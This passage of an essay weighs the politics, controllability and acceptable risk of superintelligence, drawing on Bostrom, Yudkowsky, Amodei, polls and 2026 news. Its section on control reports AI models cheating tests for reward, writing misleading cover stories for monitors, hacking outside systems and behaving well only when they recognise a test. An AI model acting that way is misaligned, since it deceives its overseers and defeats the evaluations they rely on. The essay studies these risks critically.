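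A writer in Current Affairs attacks the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects to strengthening the US military under its current president. The problem does not depend on the writer's view of the president. Elections change governments, but a coalition with overwhelming military superiority might be hard to disarm if a member stopped being democratic. The leader of a member state could also use its AI at home, in the ways that Davidson and colleagues describe. People outside the coalition would have no vote in it, so on Pettit's account it would dominate them even if it shared its medicines generously.

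Amodei also has doubts about the imperfect institutions that would make up the coalition. In January 2026 he wrote that it was deeply unclear whether society had the maturity to wield the power it was about to receive, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

US policy has followed only part of the plan. At a summit in India in February 2026, the government offered allies American AI technology and rejected global governance of AI in favor of national "sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A coalition of democracies would be smaller than a global authority, but its members would still have to accept common rules about what to build and when to stop.

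### Whether anyone can control the systems

A Sysop, a guardian and a coalition would all fail if their makers could not give an AI the aims they intended. The evidence from 2026 on whether developers can do this is mixed, and it comes from systems well short of superintelligence.

Encouragingly, good behavior can carry over from one situation to a very different one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This training reduced the models' misbehavior to about zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training them on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

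The study also found that a good test score can mislead. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but not in separate audits. They had apparently learned to handle that kind of case without becoming better behaved in general. Makers of a superintelligence could be misled in the same way, since they could not test it beforehand in most of the situations it would face.

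In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was more pessimistic. His *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues finding some methods that generalize, since Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out.

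*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

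The sources gave two main reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

Tests are much less informative when dangerous systems can recognize them and behave well. Suppose 10 percent of new systems have dangerous aims, and a test catches 90 percent of those and never fails a safe system. A system that passes then has only about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous systems recognize the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, a system that passes has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. That is barely below the original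 10 percent, so people deciding whether to hand over control of the Solar System would have learned almost nothing from the test.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the companies' public statements are consistent with their accounts. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

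Some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use and sell only selected products made with them. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also give a few companies sole access to the most capable systems, which is one of the dangers *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies. Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that its makers can't control might also do harm from inside the company.

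### The White House accord

The US government has so far left most of this to the companies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

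On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, though the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

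Outside auditors could find problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An external auditor might have been harder to dismiss. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and a company that departed from the accord by ignoring its auditor's advice would not be breaking a law.

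The public also needs to know the rules before it can challenge them, and Pettit holds that power dominates people unless they can contest it in public. Three weeks before the signing, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced systems. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and asked the government to develop the framework openly.

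## Whether the promised life is worth the risk of building it

Auditors can estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster, but someone still has to decide how much risk is worth accepting. That decision depends partly on how good life would be if everything went right. In 2003 Bostrom warned of a false utopia that would look desirable but lack something essential. Two decades later he wrote a book about what life in a real utopia might be like.

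### A world that doesn't need human effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. No practical task would then require human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental." People could also alter human nature however they liked.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom treats the loss of paid work, which he calls "shallow redundancy", as the easier problem. His answer is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. "Deep redundancy" would also remove the practical reasons for much of what people do in their free time. Someone who jogs to stay healthy would no longer need to, since nanobots could condition her body while she slept. Someone who wanted to learn Italian could have a machine edit the language into her brain.

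*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the purposes that Bostrom thinks would survive. The options depend on how strict a person is about what makes a life worthwhile. Someone who only wants to feel good could have a machine stimulate their brain into lasting bliss. Someone who considers that cheating could spend their time appreciating great art, or scientific discoveries, which are still beautiful if a machine made them. Bostrom suggests that small pleasures would last too, and that a cup of tea on a person's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

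People who want to be able to fail could play sports and games. Climbers already go up Everest on foot rather than by helicopter because they think the helicopter doesn't count. People who want to be useful are harder to satisfy. Someone could give a friend a reason to climb Everest by vowing to be sad unless the friend does it, but the reviewer finds this gimmicky. Playing for a team that a whole town cares about is a more natural example.

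People with the strictest standards for purpose want one that nobody invented for their benefit. Bostrom's best suggestions for them are ritual and remembrance. A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her wish that they remember her.

### Redesigning one's own mind

In a post-instrumental world, where human effort is no longer needed for practical ends, enhancement would also relieve boredom. A person who had run out of art they could appreciate might become better at noticing fine differences, or change what they find interesting. They could even install a deep sense of meaning, but this brings back the endorsement problem, because an installed feeling is no evidence that a life is meaningful.

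Some of today's reasons for wanting enhancement would disappear. A doctor might now want a better memory so she can treat patients better. If her patients didn't need her, she could still want enhancement to understand more, enjoy more or keep up with her friends, but not to help her patients.

Bostrom offers two reasons for optimism about life in a solved world. Pleasure, beauty and absorbing challenges might make up for a lack of meaning, and such a life might be meaningful anyway. According to a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and notes that a solved world would give people more opportunity to do so.

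Hammerton thinks this leaves the main question open. Bostrom doesn't explain how much pleasure and meaning are each worth, so it remains unclear whether pleasure could compensate for lost meaning. He also doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals, so he has shown only that lives in utopia would be meaningful on at least one plausible theory.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift next year, leaving little reason to hold the contest. Religion might suffer too if a superintelligence worked out which faith, if any, was true.

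The reviewer prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, "utopia-free zones" where the machines would not rescue anyone. But a climber there might fall into a crevasse and shout that she has changed her mind. If the machines save her, the danger was never real, but if they don't, they let a terrified person die because of something she agreed to earlier.

### Steering one's own life

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that people could still find meaning in life if AI surpassed them. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't bother them much. People still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion, which supports his point. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than paid work. But a nurse who values her work because patients need her would lose more than chess players did if AI could replace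 her.

Yudkowsky raised a different problem in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. Suppose a superintelligence ensures that a woman has at least $1 million. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. Although she seems to have earned almost all of the money, the machine would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. A different machine might give her $1 million regardless of what she was going to do.

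| | Machine that makes up the difference | Machine that always gives $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| She works hard | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| She does nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What her work adds | Nothing | $999,750 |

The machine that gives her more money also leaves her more control, because the result still depends on what she does. Yudkowsky concluded that help can harm people if it breaks the link between their choices and what happens to them. It can also weaken them if they rely on it too much, as happens to some children with large trust funds. He rejected the idea that a superintelligence could pretend it wasn't going to help, because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

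His tentative solution was the kind of world his vanishing overseer would leave behind, with better rules that stay the same for everyone. People could learn the rules and use them for their own ends, as they learned how gravity works and built airplanes, and no machine would adjust each person's life.

Simple rules may not be enough, though. Even "No child starves" takes intelligence to apply. A superintelligence might also predict how everyone's life would go under each possible set of rules, so by choosing the rules it would still be choosing the outcomes. Yudkowsky accepted that how a machine reaches its decision matters as well as what it decides. People living under the rules could not easily check how the machine had reached its decision.

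### What cures leave unanswered

Many people in the AI industry hope that medical progress will win over the public. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) thinks they misunderstand what people fear. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 percent worried about AI taking jobs, the most common fear in every state. Work gives people status, company and some control over their lives as well as pay. In another poll she cites, Americans preferred new well-paid jobs to government income support. Teslo, who comes from biology, considers curing disease a noble mission, but not if it permanently makes most people's existence matter less.

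The poll fits her argument, but people might also prefer jobs because they don't trust a government to keep paying them. A better question would be whether they would still want a job if they had a good income that nobody could take away. Illness destroys agency too. A woman with ALS loses almost all control over her daily life, and a cure would give it back. Teslo leaves open whether people have to choose between cures and agency, and if they don't, her argument is a reason to demand both.

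In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies and who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The builder didn't want this outcome, but thought it much better than his main fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found that this kind of thinking was not unusual there. This is only one person's impression, but if it is right, some of the people taking the risk would prefer a different future from the one they expect if they succeed.

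### How much risk a longer life could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much danger would be worth accepting to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. He uses the surgery comparison because everyone now alive is going to die of something, and about 170,000 people die every day.

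His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Let p be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, they have an average of 1,400. Launching therefore raises average remaining life if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − p > 0.029. The condition holds for any risk of death below 97 percent.

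The 40 years is the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. This is probably slightly too low, because people who have reached 30 have already avoided dying young. The error hardly matters, since even 50 years would lower the limit only to 96 percent.

The 1,400-year life expectancy matters much more. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at 0.07 percent forever, people would live an average of 1 / 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. The figure therefore assumes that a superintelligence cures aging completely, and it is still uncertain whether or how soon that could happen.

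The simple model also treats every year as equally valuable. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In his more cautious models, he calculates the value of remaining life by raising the number of years left to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Using the square root is more cautious still. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case, assuming people have 40 years left without superintelligence.

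| Average years left if it succeeds | All years count equally | Years to the power 0.74 | Square root of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97 percent | 93 percent | 83 percent |
| 120 | 67 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 60 | 33 percent | 26 percent | 18 percent |

The middle row is roughly what Amodei's 150-year lifespan would give someone who is 30 today. In the bottom row, people gain only 20 years, a case Bostrom also considers. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the first limit in that row would rise from 33 percent to 67 percent.

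Even the cautious columns may allow too much risk. With the power of 0.74, a person with 40 years left should accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for the chance to live 80 more years instead. With the square root, they should accept a 29 percent chance. Many healthy people would probably refuse both.

A superintelligence might also spare humanity but fail to cure aging. Suppose it has only a 10 percent chance of curing aging and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Average remaining life after success is then 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). The limit on acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 77 percent if all years count equally, and from 83 percent to 33 percent if their value follows the square root.

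### How long to wait

People could also launch a superintelligence later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a twentieth each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die in an ordinary year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only 1.25 points and the wait is worthwhile. After nearly nine years, the risk is down to 32 percent. Another year would lower it by 1.6 points, but the loss would be 1.7 points, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

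The formula in the paper's appendix gives the following results for an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.8 years | 32 percent |
| 20 percent | 7.3 years | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur while people wait. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a long wait is unnecessary. Most of the waits Bostrom calculates are shorter than ten years.

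One of his inputs makes waiting look worse than it is. His model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of humanity. The higher rate gives the right average remaining life but overstates deaths in the first years. With 0.76 percent, the best wait in the table's second row rises from 8.8 years to about 28, and the risk at launch falls from 32 percent to 12 percent. The best wait is somewhere between those two figures, because the death rate among people alive today will rise above 0.76 percent as they get older.

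Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they could study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, developers should get a system ready to launch quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

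During the pause, developers could test the system and launch it only if the results were good enough. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80 percent risk would pass three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, but one with a 20 percent risk would do so 51 percent of the time. The tests would therefore catch most of the riskiest systems but miss many that were still very dangerous. They would be even less useful if the system could tell when it was being tested.

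The advice to hurry depends on that burst of safety progress. Companies reportedly already struggle to control their strongest unreleased models, which suggests that having a system doesn't by itself make it safe, although having one might still help researchers learn faster.

Somebody would have to be able to pause, too. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety, but he estimates that any lead is only a small number of months, which may be less than the pause requires. Governments could impose a longer one, separately or by treaty. He lists many ways this could go wrong:

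- Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programs.
- Enforcement might require a powerful system of control that governments later abuse.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress would be more explosive when the pause ended.
- A temporary pause might become permanent.

Because of such problems, he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

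If people were confident that weaker AI would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch a superintelligence, because most people alive today would live long enough to benefit.

### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's models count only people who already exist. Let F be the value of all future generations, measured in years of life for each person alive today. If those generations will exist unless a superintelligence kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching only if:

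(1 − p) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

This simplifies to p < 1,360 / (1,400 + F). If future generations matter as much as 1,400 years for each person now alive, the limit falls from 97 percent to 49 percent, and if they matter a hundred times as much, it falls to 1 percent. A superintelligence might also protect future people from other disasters or give them better lives, which would raise the limit. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

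In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, is furious that Bostrom left future generations for later work. He thinks this restriction lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then deny recommending it. Many people alive today also care about future generations, so leaving those generations out ignores some of what existing people want.

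Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the restricted view all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated view, like a faction in a parliament, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but the 97 percent figure follows from only that one part.

According to a footnote in the paper, p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would approve of that exchange. Bostrom has replied that the simple model only describes the effect on life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, partly because it leaves out who gains and who loses. It also leaves out fates worse than death, such as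 Yudkowsky's hell polis.

Children have the most reason to object. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth a year, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying each year would do best with a launch in about six months. A healthy 10-year-old in a rich country, who is very unlikely to die soon, would do best to wait around 40 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent.

Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that if society gives priority to those who are worse off, the best launch date for everyone also moves earlier. Someone arguing on behalf of children could reply that a person who has lived 70 years has had a full life, while a child has not. Bostrom thinks extra years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because people now spend them in poor health. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital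 patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

He also considers people's concern for their families. Grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Even if this leaves the average preferred date unchanged, a 10-year-old could still face a risk that her grandmother wanted to take.

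Poor people have more to gain from an early launch only if they receive the treatments, and new medicines have often taken years to reach them. If the launch went wrong, they would die at the same time as everyone else.

Häggström's broadest objection is that the model uses well-being in place of people's actual preferences. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. One could answer that people haven't thought about it enough and would accept more risk if they did. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he opposes it when building the AI might kill everyone.

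### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to having surgery. The comparison may explain why someone would want to take the risk, but it doesn't show that they may take it for others. A patient who chooses heart surgery risks her own life, and other patients can refuse the same operation. Nobody could opt out of the risk from a superintelligence, because its launch would endanger people whether or not they had agreed to it.

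Häggström points out that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody will always refuse. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. But if 60 percent of people agreed, about 3.3 billion would still face a risk of death they had not accepted. Democracies impose some dangers on minorities, such as those from traffic and power plants, but these are far smaller and don't threaten everyone at once.

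Supporters of an early launch can make a similar complaint about a ban. If a majority voted against superintelligence, a dying woman could say that her neighbors had taken away her only chance of a cure. Her claim deserves sympathy, and it means that delay needs a justification too. But medicine already distinguishes between risks patients take for themselves and risks they impose on others. Doctors may let a dying patient try a dangerous drug, but they would not let her take one that might also kill everyone else in the hospital.

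A few companies are deciding how fast to build superhuman AI. Their leaders and investors face the same danger as everyone else, but they stand to gain far more money, power and fame if they succeed. That personal stake makes them poor judges of whether the risk is worth taking, and they may accept a higher risk than the public would.

Polls give no sign that the American public has agreed. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll the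 same month, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

These answers don't amount to a refusal either. Someone who fears the risk may still accept it, and someone who wants slower progress may still want a superintelligence eventually. None of the questions asked whether people would accept a particular chance of extinction for a particular chance of a much longer life. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population. But people who want to expose others to serious danger normally need their consent first, and the absence of a clear refusal isn't enough.

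Voters also have no obvious way to turn their concern into a decision. AP-NORC found that 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders report that even AI company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage.

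On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

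The lawsuit lets opponents make the companies defend their decision in public. But a court would decide whether the companies had broken California law, not whether humanity had agreed to the risk. If the nonprofits won, a few judges would have made the choice instead of a few executives. A ruling also would not bind developers in China, so it might cause the relocation that Bostrom warns about.

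People can also avoid asking for consent by treating superintelligence as inevitable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of spreading this idea while claiming that only they can keep people safe. The builder Teslo spoke to likewise said that nobody could stop superintelligence now. Each company may be right that its rivals would continue without it, but if they all keep going for that reason, they help make that belief true. Governments could change this by restraining them all at once.

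People also need to know what they might gain before they can accept a risk. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Cave, a University of Cambridge academic writing for the DeepMind Institute, draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century and proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope. Humility is hard to reconcile with a launch nobody could reverse. People might also want very different things. Someone who wanted cancer cured but did not want to live for 1,400 years or have a better mind might be content with weaker, safer systems.

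People would be best informed if they voted during the pause that Bostrom recommends, when developers had a system ready and tested. They could then vote on a measured risk instead of a guess. But by then the companies would have spent enormous sums, those who controlled the system could use it to influence the vote, and if the system could escape, people would have been in danger before anyone asked them.
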